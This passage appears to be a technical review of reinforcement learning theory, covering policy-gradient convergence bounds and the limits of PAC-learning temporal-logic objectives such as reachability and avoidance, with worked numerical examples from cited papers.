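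The natural policy gradient rescales the gradient so that the factors d(s) and π(a|s) disappear. It multiplies the probability of each action by exp(η·A(s,a)/(1−γ)) and then normalises. In the three-action example, with the same bad start and step size of 0.4, the policy plays the best action 99% of the time after about 155 iterations. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if the step size is large enough, 2/((1−γ)²ε) iterations suffice to come within ε of the optimal value, whatever the number of states and actions. Their proof assumes that the advantages are known exactly in every state, but a learner has to estimate them from data.

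*Structure Matters* (2024) removes the delay in the chain in a different way. Its method, DynPG, works backward, training the policy for one decision at a time while the later decisions, already trained, stay fixed. The value of continuing is therefore correct from the start, and the number of gradient steps is at most polynomial in 1/(1−γ).

Entropy regularisation is more common in practice. It adds a bonus for randomness, weighted by a temperature τ, so that no action's probability falls to zero. Mei and colleagues prove that the gap to the optimum of this modified objective then shrinks exponentially in t. But with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the optimal policy for that objective plays the best action only 73% of the time. Lowering τ reduces the bias but can slow learning. Mei and colleagues also consider switching the bonus off after a while, and their bound on the time before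 the switch grows like e^(1/τ), which is about 22,000 for τ = 0.1 and 3 × 10⁴³ for τ = 0.01. Agarwal and colleagues use a stronger penalty on small probabilities, the log barrier, and obtain a polynomial bound for the best policy found during training.

*Beyond Softmax and Entropy* (Labbi, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2026) states that no polynomial guarantee is known for softmax with entropy. It proves an explicit bound for sampled gradients that is exponential in 1/((1−γ)³ε). Replacing both the softmax and the entropy with versions based on Tsallis divergences, a family with parameter α, gives a polynomial bound. The next table applies the bounds to an MDP with 10 equally likely starting states, 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1. It sets D = 1 and, for the sampled methods, ignores constant factors.

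| Method | Gradients | Sufficient according to the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient | exact | 20,000 iterations |
| Softmax with log barrier | exact | 5 × 10¹⁷ iterations |
| Softmax with entropy | sampled | a number of samples with six million digits |
| Tsallis version, α = 0.5 | sampled | about 10¹²⁵ samples |

The plug-in method's bound for an MDP of this size was 5.2 × 10¹¹ samples. The last two rows bound the expected gap. This is enough for a PAC guarantee, because if the expected gap is εδ, the gap exceeds ε with probability at most δ. So these algorithms have finite-sample guarantees, but the numbers are no more useful to an engineer than a limit theorem. They are upper bounds, and the true requirement may be far smaller.

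Labbi and colleagues also tried the Tsallis version inside PPO, a widely used policy gradient method for neural networks. One test was DeepSea, a grid in which only one sequence of L moves earns the reward, so random play finds it with probability 2^(−L). On the largest grids, with L of 40 and 50, a version with α = 0.7 learned fastest and earned the most reward over 25 random seeds. On a pole-balancing task, values of α below 1 had a small advantage that grew as the rewards became noisier. No single α was best everywhere, and the theorems don't cover PPO.

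### Neural-network policies

Most neural-network policies for discrete actions end in a softmax, so their gradients also contain the factor π(a|s), and a nearly deterministic bad policy still gets a tiny gradient. The theorems don't apply to these networks, because they assume a separate parameter for every state and action. In a network, learning in one state changes the policy in others. This might shorten the delays in the chain or create new ones, and neither the convergence proof nor the lower bound shows which.

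For policies with limited capacity, Agarwal and colleagues bound the loss of a natural gradient method by three terms. The first shrinks with more iterations and the second with more data, but the third, √(4Aβ)/(1−γ), remains. Here A is the number of actions and β is the average squared error of the best available fit to the action values, measured on the states that a good policy visits. With 4 actions, γ = 0.99 and values that can reach 100, a typical error of 0.1 allows a loss of 40.

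However, softmax policy gradient can converge to the optimum despite a large fitting error. *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows this for policies that are linear in a set of features, if a suitable linear function ranks the actions in the same order as their true rewards. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for problems with a single state. An engineer who doesn't know the rewards can't check this ranking condition in advance.

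Theory for PPO is more recent. *An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* (Döring, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence under standard assumptions and describes PPO's foundations as still incomplete. The paper treats PPO as approximate policy gradient ascent, whereas Li and colleagues class it with the natural gradient methods and see their lower bound as a reason for PPO's practical success. These views suggest different speeds on the chain, so it is too early to assume that PPO converges at the natural gradient's rate.

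Developers also use policy gradients to fine-tune language models. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) treats the prompt as the state and the complete response as a single action with one reward. If the model gives a correct response with probability one in a million, it must generate a million responses on average before one earns a reward. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, any algorithm that sees only this final reward may need a number of reward queries exponential in the response's length to improve much on the original model. A better update rule would not remove this obstacle, because every such algorithm lacks the same information. Checking the response after each token supplies some of that information and eases the exponential dependence on length.

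## Eventually reach, always avoid: objectives that no fixed sample size secures

No algorithm has a PAC guarantee for "eventually reach the goal", "never enter a bad state", or any other requirement in linear temporal logic (LTL) for which no fixed number of steps is enough to decide every path. If the objective is discounted reward, an engineer whose policy gradient method learns too slowly can switch to an algorithm with a finite-sample guarantee, but switching doesn't help with these LTL objectives.

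### Requirements on endless paths

LTL came into use in the 1970s as a language for checking that systems behave correctly. A formula combines propositions, statements such as "the pole is up" that are true or false in each state. It joins them with "and", "or" and "not", and with operators about time: G for "always", F for "eventually", X for "at the next step" and U for "until". As with "eventually reach h", each path scores 1 or 0, and a policy's value is the probability that its run satisfies the formula.

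Yang and colleagues write three classic control exercises in this language:

- Balancing a pole on a cart is G up: the pole always stays up.
- Driving a car to a goal is F goal: the car eventually gets there.
- Swinging up a pendulum is F G up: from some step onwards, the pendulum stays up.

These formulas appeal to engineers because they can state what they want without designing a reward function, which is hard to get right. But no fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether one of these formulas holds. A fall refutes "always up", but no finite path confirms it, because a pole that has stood for a million steps may still fall. Arrival confirms "eventually reach the goal", but no finite delay refutes it. A finite path can neither confirm nor refute "eventually always up", because the pendulum may fall any finite number of times before it settles.

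A formula is finitary if there is a number H such that any two paths with the same first H steps either both satisfy it or both violate it. "Up now and at the next step" is finitary with H = 2. Finitary formulas are the smallest of seven classes into which Manna and Pnueli sorted LTL in 1987:

| Class | What its formulas require | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Finitary | something about the first H steps | up for two steps |
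| Guarantee | something happens at least once | eventually reach the goal |
| Safety | something holds at every step | always stay up |
| Obligation | a logical combination of guarantee and safety | reach the goal and never touch lava |
| Persistence | something fails only finitely often | eventually always up |
| Recurrence | something happens infinitely often | keep returning to the charger |
| Reactivity | a logical combination of recurrence and persistence | keep returning to the charger and eventually stay upright |

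"Safety" here is a technical term for requirements whose violations always show up at some definite step, whether or not anyone could get hurt. Even if a life depends on it, "eventually deliver the medicine" is not a safety formula, because at any step the medicine could still be delivered later.

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. This fits the earlier result that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. LTL scores are either 0 or 1, so two scores within one half of each other must be equal. An LTL objective is therefore uniformly continuous exactly when its score depends only on the first H steps, for some H.

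Ordinary continuity requires only that each path has some finite prefix that fixes its score, and the length of that prefix may differ from path to path. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* notes that, for objectives on infinite paths, this is equivalent to requiring a single H that works for every path. Suppose that no single H works. Then there are undecided prefixes of every length. Only finitely many labels are possible at each step, so some first label begins infinitely many undecided prefixes, some second label continues infinitely many of those, and so on. Together these labels form an infinite path that is never decided. We can therefore show that a formula is not finitary by finding one path that leaves it undecided forever, such as one where the pole never falls.

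### The lower bound

The corridor and its twin, where each push opens a door with an unknown probability p, are enough to prove the impossibility for "eventually reach h". Any policy's values in the two environments add up to 1, even if the policy depends on the history, because the action that causes the exit leads to h in one environment and to q in the other. So for any ε below one half, no policy is ε-optimal in both.

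If none of the learner's N samples shows an exit, its output has the same distribution in both environments. The probabilities of this output being ε-optimal in the corridor and of it being ε-optimal in the twin add up to at most 1, so the learner fails with probability at least one half in at least one of the environments.

The probability of seeing no exit is at least (1−p)^N. In the less favourable environment the learner's overall failure probability is therefore at least ½(1−p)^N, and a PAC guarantee requires this to be no more than δ. Solving for N gives

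N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1−p).

For δ = 0.05, the bound gives these values:

| p | Smallest possible N |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 230 |
| 0.001 | 2,302 |
| 0.000001 | about 2.3 million |

The earlier figure of 2,995 for p = 0.001 was the number of pushes needed to see an exit with probability 95%. A learner that tosses a coin when it has seen no exit will still be right half the time in that case. Its overall probability of failure is exactly ½(1−p)^N, so no better bound is possible in the corridor.

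The bound grows without limit as p tends to zero, which confirms that no single N is large enough for every corridor. Loosening the tolerance doesn't help, because the bound is the same for ε = 0.49 as for ε = 0.01. The bound does depend on the failure probability δ, and it disappears once δ reaches one half, because a coin toss then meets the requirement.

The bound also holds for the objective "never enter q". Every policy eventually leaves g with probability 1, so avoiding q is equivalent to reaching h in these two environments. The bound holds for a learner with a generative model too, since querying g directly is equivalent to another push.

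### Every other non-finitary formula

Yang and colleagues show that engineers can't get around one bad formula by choosing a similar one. They turn the corridor into a counterexample for each non-finitary formula, using what they call an uncommittable word, where a word is the sequence of labels along a path.

A path on which the pole stays up forever satisfies "always up", but after any number of steps a single fall would still violate the formula. In general, a satisfying path is uncommittable if it consists of a finite opening w_a followed by endless repetitions of a block w_b, and there are blocks w_c and w_d such that, however many times w_b has occurred, continuing with w_c and then repeating w_d forever violates the formula. Likewise, a violating path is uncommittable if switching to a different continuation could always satisfy the formula. An example is a run that never reaches the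 goal, because at every point it could still reach the goal at the next step.

For an uncommittable satisfying path, the construction lengthens the corridor to fit these blocks. The state g becomes a chain of states labelled with w_a and w_b, and a failed push sends the agent back to the start of w_b. The state h becomes a loop labelled w_b, and q becomes a chain labelled w_c that ends in a loop labelled w_d. An agent satisfies the formula if it exits to h, where it repeats w_b forever, and violates it if it exits to q. Each policy's probability of satisfying the formula therefore equals its probability of reaching h, so the same lower bound holds. For an uncommittable violating path, the construction swaps the labels of h and q.

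For "eventually always up", the states g and h can both have the label "up" and q the label "down". An agent still in g looks successful so far, but the next push may send it to q permanently.

It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable path. Any LTL formula has an equivalent automaton with finitely many states, which reads the labels one by one and accepts or rejects according to the states it visits infinitely often. If no accepting cycle leads to a rejecting cycle, the formula is certain to hold once the run reaches an accepting cycle, so a finite prefix confirms it and it belongs to the guarantee class. Any formula outside that class must therefore have an accepting cycle that leads to a rejecting one. The path into the accepting cycle gives w_a, the accepting cycle w_b, the path from there to the rejecting cycle w_c, and the rejecting cycle w_d.

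The same argument with satisfaction and violation swapped shows that every formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable violating path. A formula in both classes is finitary, so every non-finitary formula falls outside at least one of them.

The automaton is also the reason the boundary is exact for LTL but not for objectives in general. The contrived objective built on abaabaaab… is learnable without being continuous because its one exceptional path never settles into a repeating block. A finite automaton can't single out such a path, so no LTL formula can be an exception of this kind.

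### Existing algorithms in the corridor

Yang and colleagues also ran 15 published combinations of methods, each pairing one of five schemes for turning an LTL formula into rewards with one of three standard learning algorithms (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA). The main test was "eventually reach h" in the corridor, with ε = 0.1. They used five values of p, spaced geometrically from 0.1 to 0.001, and 21 sample sizes from 10 to 100,000. For each value of p and sample size, they repeated the training until their estimate of the probability of an ε-optimal result had a standard deviation of at most 0.01, which takes about 2,500 runs when that probability is near one half.

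For each p, the success probability rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve as the sample size grows, and it rises later for smaller p. A learner that tossed a coin would start at one half, whereas one whose untrained policy happened to be wrong in the test environment would start at 0, as here, though the paper doesn't discuss this.

The paper describes the number of samples needed for 90% success as growing "exponentially" as p decreases, which could be misread as exponential growth in 1/p. The lower bound grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. Each step in the sweep divides p by about 3.2 and so multiplies the bound by about 3.2, which makes the growth exponential in the number of steps. For 90% success, the bound is 16, 51, 161, 509 and 1,609 samples at the five values of p. Particular algorithms may need many more, but the coin-tossing learner shows that success in the corridor requires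 only growth in proportion to 1/p.

A second test used a grid in which the agent has to reach a goal without stepping on cells that trap it forever. Here each move fails with probability p, leaving the agent where it is, and p ranged from 0.6 to 0.9. The algorithms needed thousands of samples, in some cases more than 90,000, and the curves again depended on p.

Experiments with five values of p show that practical algorithms are sensitive to the quantity in the proof, though only the proof establishes the impossibility. An engineer doesn't know which curve applies. After 1,000 samples, the coin-tossing learner fails with probability 0.00002 if p is 0.01, and 0.18 if p is 0.001.

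### Avoidance without a corridor

Alur and colleagues reached a similar result at the same time. They prove that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of avoidance objectives, and note that the proof can be adapted to reachability. Their theorem is weaker than that of Yang and colleagues, because it shows only that some objectives in the class are unlearnable. But its example is closer to what people usually mean by avoiding harm.

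The agent starts in a safe state, where it can stay or move permanently to a second safe state. In one environment, each step in the second state carries a small probability x of entering a bad state, while the starting state carries no such risk. In the other environment, the risks are swapped. Staying in the starting state forever has value 1 in the first environment and 0 in the second, and no policy is ε-optimal in both for ε below one half.

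Their PAC guarantee is a mistake bound, which in this proof means that, with probability 90%, at most N outputs are bad. To meet the bound, more than half of the first 2N+1 outputs must be ε-optimal in whichever environment the algorithm faces. If x is small enough, there is at least a 90% chance that no leak occurs during those outputs, and without a leak the data look the same in both environments. The same outputs would then need to include a majority that is ε-optimal in one environment and a majority that is ε-optimal in the other. This is impossible, because two majorities must share at least one output and no output is ε-optimal in both environments. For N = 1,000, x = 0.00005 is small enough to rule out the bound.

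The underlying weakness is that avoidance objectives are not robust, meaning that a tiny error in the estimated probabilities can make the best policy for the estimate worthless in reality. Suppose that action a₁ is always safe and a₂ always leads to harm, but each of these probabilities is estimated as 0.999999 instead of 1. According to the estimate, repeating a₁ will eventually cause harm, so a₁ has value 0, while a₂ has a one-in-a-million chance of permanent safety. The best policy for the estimate is therefore a₂, which in reality is certain to cause harm. Discounted reward doesn't have this problem, because small errors in the probabilities cause only small errors in a policy's value.

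### No faithful translation into discounted reward

Alur and colleagues prove that no translation of LTL formulas into discounted rewards preserves the optimal policy in every environment, even for "eventually reach the goal". Such a translation would have let ordinary algorithms learn LTL objectives, since discounted reward is learnable.

In their counterexample, the agent makes one choice. Action a₁ takes it to the goal with probability p₁ and otherwise to a dead end. Action a₂ takes it to a waiting state, from which it moves to the goal with probability x at each step. If x is positive, waiting reaches the goal with probability 1, so a₂ is optimal whenever p₁ is below 1. If x is zero, waiting never reaches the goal and a₁ is optimal.

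The obvious translation gives a reward of 1 on arrival. With γ = 0.99, p₁ = 0.9 and x = 0.001, action a₁ has a value of 0.9 and a₂ has a value of only 0.09, because a₂ usually arrives late. The learner therefore prefers a 10% chance of permanent failure to a wait that always succeeds. Raising γ to 0.9999 increases the value of a₂ to 0.909 and corrects the choice, but if x is 0.0001, that value falls to 0.5 and the choice is wrong again. In this example, γ has to exceed 1/(1 + x/9), so the correct setting depends on a probability that the learner doesn't know.

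The proof rules out every bounded reward function, including those that reward waiting or depend on the whole history. The designer has to fix the rewards before knowing p₁ and x. When p₁ = 1 and x = 0, the rewards must favour a₁ by some positive margin, or the agent might wait forever. Discounting makes the total reward after some step t negligible compared with that margin. If x is instead positive but so small that the agent almost certainly waits longer than t steps, and p₁ is slightly below 1, the discounted values hardly change. The rewards therefore still favour a₁, although only a₂ is certain to reach the goal.

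Letting the translation change the environment as well as the rewards, for example by adding states or random stops, does not fully solve the problem. Bozkurt and colleagues' scheme changes both. In any one environment, it gives the optimal policy once its discount factors are close enough to 1, but how close depends on the transition probabilities. Alur and colleagues also prove that no translation of this step-by-step kind can turn every near-optimal policy for a robust objective, such as discounted reward, into a near-optimal policy for avoidance. A PAC algorithm delivers only a near-optimal policy, so running one on the translated problem would not guarantee a near-optimal policy for avoidance.

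Reaching and avoiding do translate exactly into long-run average reward. The agent earns 1 per step after reaching the goal and 0 before, so its average over an endless run is 1 if it ever arrives. A PAC algorithm for average reward would therefore also be one for reachability, so without further assumptions average reward has no PAC algorithm either.

### The worst case and the typical case

These are worst-case theorems. They show that for every N there is an environment in which N samples are too few, but they don't show that engineers meet such environments in practice. In a corridor with p = 0.1, 22 pushes are enough for a 5% failure probability. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that learning algorithms for LTL have worked well in practice, even with continuous states, and that realistic environments may have structure that makes learning possible.

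This is a fair objection to reading the theorem as a forecast of failure. It is weaker when somebody wants a guarantee, because the guarantee would have to state the facts about the environment that the good performance depends on. The counterexample needs only a rare event whose consequences depend on the agent's choice, and machines that seldom break down have many such events.

Prior knowledge can give a lower bound on the failure probability than the worst case does. An engineer who is 99% sure that p is at least 0.001 can stop after 2,302 pushes with a failure probability of at most about 5.5%, since the coin-tossing learner fails no more than half the time in the remaining 1% of cases. This bound depends on the 99% being justified, and data in which nothing has happened do little to justify it.

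Palasamudram and colleagues list several kinds of knowledge that restore a full PAC guarantee: a lower bound on the transition probabilities, the time the environment takes to mix, and an expected distance. A map of which transitions are possible would solve the corridor example immediately, because it shows which door leads where. But in general a map alone is not enough. Suppose either door can lead to either room. In one environment, a₁ leads to h on nine exits out of ten and a₂ on one out of ten, while in the twin these figures are swapped. Both environments have the same map, and for ε below 0.4 the lower bound from the original example still applies unchanged.

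### Setting a deadline

The theorem also suggests solving this problem by bounding the horizon. "Avoid the bad state for 10,000 steps" is finitary, so it has a PAC guarantee in every environment. In plain LTL, it is a conjunction of 10,000 terms, but researchers have designed shorter notations for such requirements.

The proof that finitary formulas are learnable runs an automaton for the formula alongside the environment and pays a reward of 1 when the automaton accepts. Nothing after step H matters, so an algorithm for fixed-length episodes can solve the combined problem. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, Yang and colleagues obtain a sufficient number of transitions of

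(SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε) · log(1/δ),

where S counts the states of the combined environment. In the worst case the automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. The definition of PAC-learnable tolerates this, because the size doesn't depend on the environment, but an engineer may not.

Avoiding q in the corridor needs no extra memory, so S is 3 and A is 2. With H = 10,000, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5 × 10¹⁹ transitions. The true requirement is far smaller, and the lower-bound argument gives it almost exactly. A policy's probabilities of entering q by the deadline, in the corridor and in its twin, add up to the probability of any exit by then. If that total is at most 0.02, a policy that chooses its door at random at each step is within 0.01 of optimal in both environments. The learner therefore needs to tell them apart only when p is above about 0.000002.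 Near that threshold, it needs at least 1.14 million pushes, and 1.48 million are enough.

For these values of ε and δ, the agent needs at least 114 training steps for each step of promised avoidance. A robot that makes ten decisions a second completes 10,000 steps in 17 minutes, but needs about 32 hours for the 1.14 million training pushes. The same assurance for a year of operation would require at least 114 years of experience. Many simulators running in parallel could supply this experience much sooner, but only if they reproduce the rare transitions with the right probabilities.

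Up to its deadline, a bounded formula gives a harm at step 1,000 the same weight as a harm at step 1, so it handles late harm better than discounting does. It requires nothing after the deadline, so if the deadline is step 10,000, a policy that enters the bad state at step 10,001 is still optimal. Requiring at every step that the next 10,000 be safe would rule out such a policy, but this is equivalent to "always avoid", so the guarantee no longer holds.

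Deadlines can also change which policy is best. In the example with the waiting state, let p₁ be 0.9 and x be 0.0001. Waiting always reaches the goal eventually, but only 63% of the time within 10,000 steps. With that deadline, the best policy is therefore to take the 90% chance, which leaves the agent in the dead end on one run in ten.

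## Reaching a goal in the limit: algorithms that become optimal at an unknown time

An engineer who sets no deadline on "eventually reach the goal" loses the PAC guarantee but can still get an asymptotic one. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, with probability 1 their algorithm's policy becomes exactly optimal at some time and stays optimal. Nobody can compute that time in advance, and the learner has no way to detect that it has passed.

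A learner that can eventually become optimal for reachability can do so for the rest of LTL too. The product of the environment and a formula's automaton has a set of states from which some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1. The best policy maximises the probability of reaching that set, then follows such a policy from there. The set depends only on which transitions are possible, so their exact probabilities matter only for reaching it.

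### Guessing the rarest transition

Reachability has a PAC guarantee if the learner is given p_min, a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability. Palasamudram and colleagues don't assume that p_min is known. Their algorithm runs in stages, and in stage k it sets its guess p_k for p_min, the tolerance ε_k and the failure probability δ_k to 1/2^k. Stage 1 therefore assumes that every possible transition has a probability of at least 1/2, and stage 10 lowers that minimum to 1/1,024.

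Each stage runs N_k simulations from the start state. The agent mostly takes the actions that looked best in the previous stage, but at each step it picks a random action with a fixed probability μ, so it keeps trying everything it can reach. The algorithm counts the transitions and subtracts a safety margin from each observed frequency. If an action led to the goal in 300 of 1,000 tries and to a dead end in the other 700, the margin for an error probability of 1% is 0.051. This leaves at least 0.249 for the goal and at least 0.649 for the dead end. The remaining 0.103 could belong to either. Counting it as failure gives a lower bound of 0.249 on the action's value, and counting it as success gives an upper bound of 0.351. The algorithm carries these bounds back from the goal to the start state, then outputs a policy that takes the action with the highest upper bound.

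Loops need separate treatment because, in a region where the agent can circulate forever, each state's upper bound of 1 depends on its neighbour's, and updates never lower either. The algorithm therefore merges such a region into a single state and, unless it contains the goal, gives staying there a value of 0. Before merging, it must decide that the looping actions never lead out of the region. It does so after n tries without an exit, where n is large enough that an exit of probability p_k would almost certainly have occurred.

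A wrong guess for p_min causes errors at this step. In the corridor, stage 5 has p_k = 1/32, and about 275 failed pushes on each door are enough for the algorithm to treat g as a dead end if it divides δ_k equally among its sources of error. If p is so small that no exit occurs in the rest of the stage either, the algorithm keeps treating g as a dead end and sets both bounds for "eventually reach h" to 0. The true value is 1, so the bounds agree exactly but are both wrong. A small gap between them is therefore evidence of a good policy only if p_k is no larger than p_min.

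### Why only finitely many stages fail

Let K_PAC be the first stage whose guess is at or below p_min. Palasamudram and colleagues prove that from that stage on, enough simulations make the policy ε_k-optimal with probability at least 1−δ_k. Such a stage can fail because the estimated probabilities are off by more than their margins, the algorithm misjudges a loop, or some rare transition appears too seldom in the simulations. Choosing N_k large enough keeps the sum of these three risks at or below δ_k.

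The next step is to get from near-optimal to optimal. The algorithm outputs only policies that always play the same action in a given state, and for reachability one of these is optimal. There are finitely many of them, so a positive gap separates the best value from the next best. Once ε_k is smaller than this gap, any ε_k-optimal policy among them is optimal. K_opt is the first stage, from K_PAC on, at which ε_k is smaller than the gap.

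In the earlier waiting-state example, with p₁ = 0.9 and x = 0.0001, p_min is 0.0001, so K_PAC is 14. Taking the 90% chance has value 0.9 and waiting has value 1. From stage 4 onward, ε_k is smaller than this gap of 0.1, so K_opt is also 14.

Any stage k after K_opt can still fail, with probability at most 1/2^k. From stage 14 on, the expected number of failures is at most 1/2¹⁴ + 1/2¹⁵ + … = 1/2¹³, or about 0.00012. A count with a finite expectation is finite with probability 1, so only finitely many stages fail, and after the last failure every policy is optimal. This result, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, holds even if the failures are dependent, which is useful because each stage's exploration depends on the stage before. But the failure probabilities must have a finite sum. If every stage kept a failure probability of 5%, the learner might produce a bad policy about once in twenty stages forever.

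The proof uses K_PAC and K_opt, but the algorithm does not. A learner at stage 14 cannot know whether the rarest transition has probability 0.0001 or 0.00001, and if it is 0.00001, K_PAC is 17. The theorem is compatible with the impossibility of PAC learning because K_opt is finite in each environment, but no single upper bound holds for all environments.

### How late the proof takes effect

Palasamudram and colleagues also prove how small the gap between policies can be, for environments with rational probabilities in which every policy eventually ends the run. A policy's values solve a system of linear equations with rational coefficients, so each value is a fraction, and the size of the system limits its denominator. Two different fractions with denominators q and r differ by at least 1/(qr). For S states and A actions this gives a gap of at least

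(2D)^(−2AS) · 2^(−2S),

where D is the largest common denominator that any one action's transition probabilities need. With D = 10, 5 states and 2 actions, this comes to 20^(−20) · 2^(−10), or about 10⁻²⁹. The tolerance ε_k is smaller than that only from stage 97 on.

Actual gaps can be far larger. In the waiting-state example, the formula gives stage 237, but the actual gap of 0.1 is already large enough from stage 4 on. A learner that doesn't know the transition probabilities, however, doesn't know the actual gap or D.

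The stages are also extremely long. For 5 states, 2 actions, fully random exploration and runs of at most 5 steps, the formulas in the proof give about 3 × 10¹⁵ simulations for stage 2 and a number with about 500 digits for stage 97. N_k grows exponentially with the length of the runs.

### Nine benchmarks

Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical N_k "astronomically large". They use a much smaller number in their experiments, which grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states discovered so far. They also replace the test for loops with a quicker heuristic. The convergence proof therefore doesn't cover the program they ran.

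They tested it on nine standard models, mostly of communication and coordination protocols, with ten trials each and a limit of 36 hours. The policy's probability of reaching the goal settled at the optimum, or within about 0.01 of it, at a median stage of 2. This took between 55 samples and 569 million. On the dining philosophers benchmark, where processes compete for shared resources and the optimal value is 1, the policy settled at stage 2, after about 35,000 samples. The value bounds began to close only around stage 16.

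Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, reran the same code for up to 36 hours and recorded the midpoint between the bounds. On seven of the nine benchmarks, a gap remained between the bounds at the end. On the model of the FireWire protocol, where the optimum is also 1, the midpoint was 0.12 below the optimum, which puts the lower bound at about 0.76. In the original experiments, the policy for this model had settled at the optimum after 3.4 million samples. From the bounds alone, an engineer could have promised only about a 76% chance of success, even though the policy always succeeds.

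These early settling times may be due largely to the choice of benchmarks. Six of the nine have an optimal value of 1, and Chang and Bansal explain their fast results on those six with a theorem for environments in which every reachable end state is a goal. If all six are like this, every policy reaches the goal with probability 1 and is therefore optimal, because none of the six has a region where the agent can circulate forever without reaching an end state. This doesn't explain why five of the six settled at stage 2 rather than stage 1, so the measurements may also reflect something else, such as how the program handles states it has not yet seen. In another benchmark, Zeroconf, the best achievable probability is only 0.00002, so a policy that never succeeds would look just as good. Pacman, with an optimum of 0.55, is a better test of choosing between actions, and it took seven stages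 to settle.

The delay between a correct policy and a tight bound is easier to trust than the settling times, because it doesn't depend on the policy being hard to find. To tighten the bounds, the algorithm has to rule out bad outcomes that the data haven't excluded, even if none of them is real. An engineer who waits for tight bounds may wait far longer than the task requires. Stopping earlier means relying on signs such as a policy that no longer changes. The program's own stopping rule also relies on such a sign, ending training when the gap between the bounds no longer shrinks by more than a set amount. In a slow corridor, where both bounds stay at 0, this rule could end training before the first exit.

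### From temporal logic to average reward

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, proved that a learner can become optimal in the limit for any LTL objective. They translate the formula into average reward per step over an endless run. Unlike discounted reward, average reward allows a faithful translation if the rewards can depend on earlier steps.

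In the paper's example, a car should visit a petrol station exactly once. A car that visits once and a car that never visits drive the same way for nearly all of an endless run, and a single visit doesn't change a long-run average. A reward that depends only on the current move therefore can't distinguish them. A reward machine can, because it counts the visits and gives a reward of 1 per step while the count is exactly one.

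For a general formula, the machine also records every transition the agent has seen. It gives a reward of 1 per step as long as the agent is in a region where, according to this record, it can keep satisfying the formula forever, and takes only actions that do so. If a new transition reveals a way out of the region, the machine recalculates. An agent that repeats the same actions forever sees all their possible outcomes with probability 1, so a mistaken record can't give it an average reward of 1. The drawback is the machine's size, since 5 states and 2 actions allow 50 possible transitions and 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible records.

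The learning algorithm then solves a sequence of discounted problems. In round k, it runs a PAC algorithm with discount factor 1 − 1/k, tolerance 1/k and failure probability 1/k². These failure probabilities also have a finite sum, about 1.64, so only finitely many rounds fail. Le and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, every policy from some unknown round on is exactly optimal. This is stronger than convergence in value only, which is how Palasamudram and colleagues describe the result.

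That round can come very late. In the waiting-state example, the discount factor becomes high enough only after round 90,000. By then the plug-in method's bound, even without its constants, is about 6 × 10²⁴ samples per state and action. The staged algorithm's K_opt is 14 in the same environment, but its stages are so long that it may not need fewer samples. It does, however, have a threshold defined by the environment's rarest transition and the gap between its policies.

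### A bound on regret instead

*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) objects that asymptotic guarantees give no information about performance during learning, and instead bounds the regret over K episodes. Its algorithm keeps a set of environments that fit the data and acts as if the most favourable one were the true environment. It also uses that environment to calculate a deadline for each episode, because the agent could otherwise continue forever without reaching the goal. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret grows like √K, so the average regret per episode tends to zero.

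Unlike the staged algorithm, this one needs a known p_min, but it lets an engineer calculate when to stop. Once the bound on average regret is below ε, the K policies used so far are within ε of optimal on average. This doesn't guarantee that the latest policy is within ε of optimal, but deploying one of the K policies at random gives an expected shortfall no larger than the average regret. For 5 states, 2 actions and p_min = 0.1, the bound on average regret that holds with probability 90% falls below 0.1 only after more than 2 × 10¹⁶ episodes.

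Palasamudram and colleagues consider this kind of guarantee much weaker than their own, because small regret allows infinitely many bad policies. That is true of the definitions, but the comparison ignores what each guarantee is for. An engineer who must stop training on a particular day can do more with a regret bound, if p_min is known, than with a theorem that the algorithm becomes optimal at some unknown stage.

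### Q-learning without a discount factor

Chang and Bansal's own algorithm, Quasar, is Q-learning with no step rewards and no discount factor, and it doesn't estimate transition probabilities. It fixes its value estimate at 1 for the goal and 0 for all other end states, and the usual updates carry these values back to earlier states.

The usual convergence proof for Q-learning relies on the discount factor γ, because each exact update multiplies the largest error by at most γ. Chang and Bansal instead use the expected time until a run ends. Let T_s be the longest this time can be from state s under any policy, and let T be the largest T_s. Each step uses up one unit of this time, so after they divide the error in each state by T_s, an exact update multiplies the largest scaled error by at most 1 − 1/T. With suitable step sizes and continued exploration, the estimates then converge with probability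 1, and the policy that picks the action with the highest estimate is exactly optimal from some unknown time on.

In the corridor, T is 1/p, so the factor is 1−p. For this proof, a corridor with p = 0.0001 is therefore about as hard as a discounted problem with γ = 0.9999. The learner doesn't have to know T, but without an upper bound on T, nobody can say how long convergence will take.

Quasar needs no numerical facts about the environment, but the environment's structure must prevent the agent from circulating forever without reaching an end state. Otherwise an action that keeps the agent where it is can have the same estimate as one that leads to the goal, because the agent could always leave later. If the policy always chooses to stay when the estimates are tied, the agent never leaves. Chang and Bansal point out that merging each region where the agent can circulate forever into a single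 state removes the problem, and they did this for three of the nine benchmarks before training. But merging requires knowing which transitions are possible. A learner that has only samples has the same difficulty as in the corridor, because a region without exits looks the same as one whose exits are rare.

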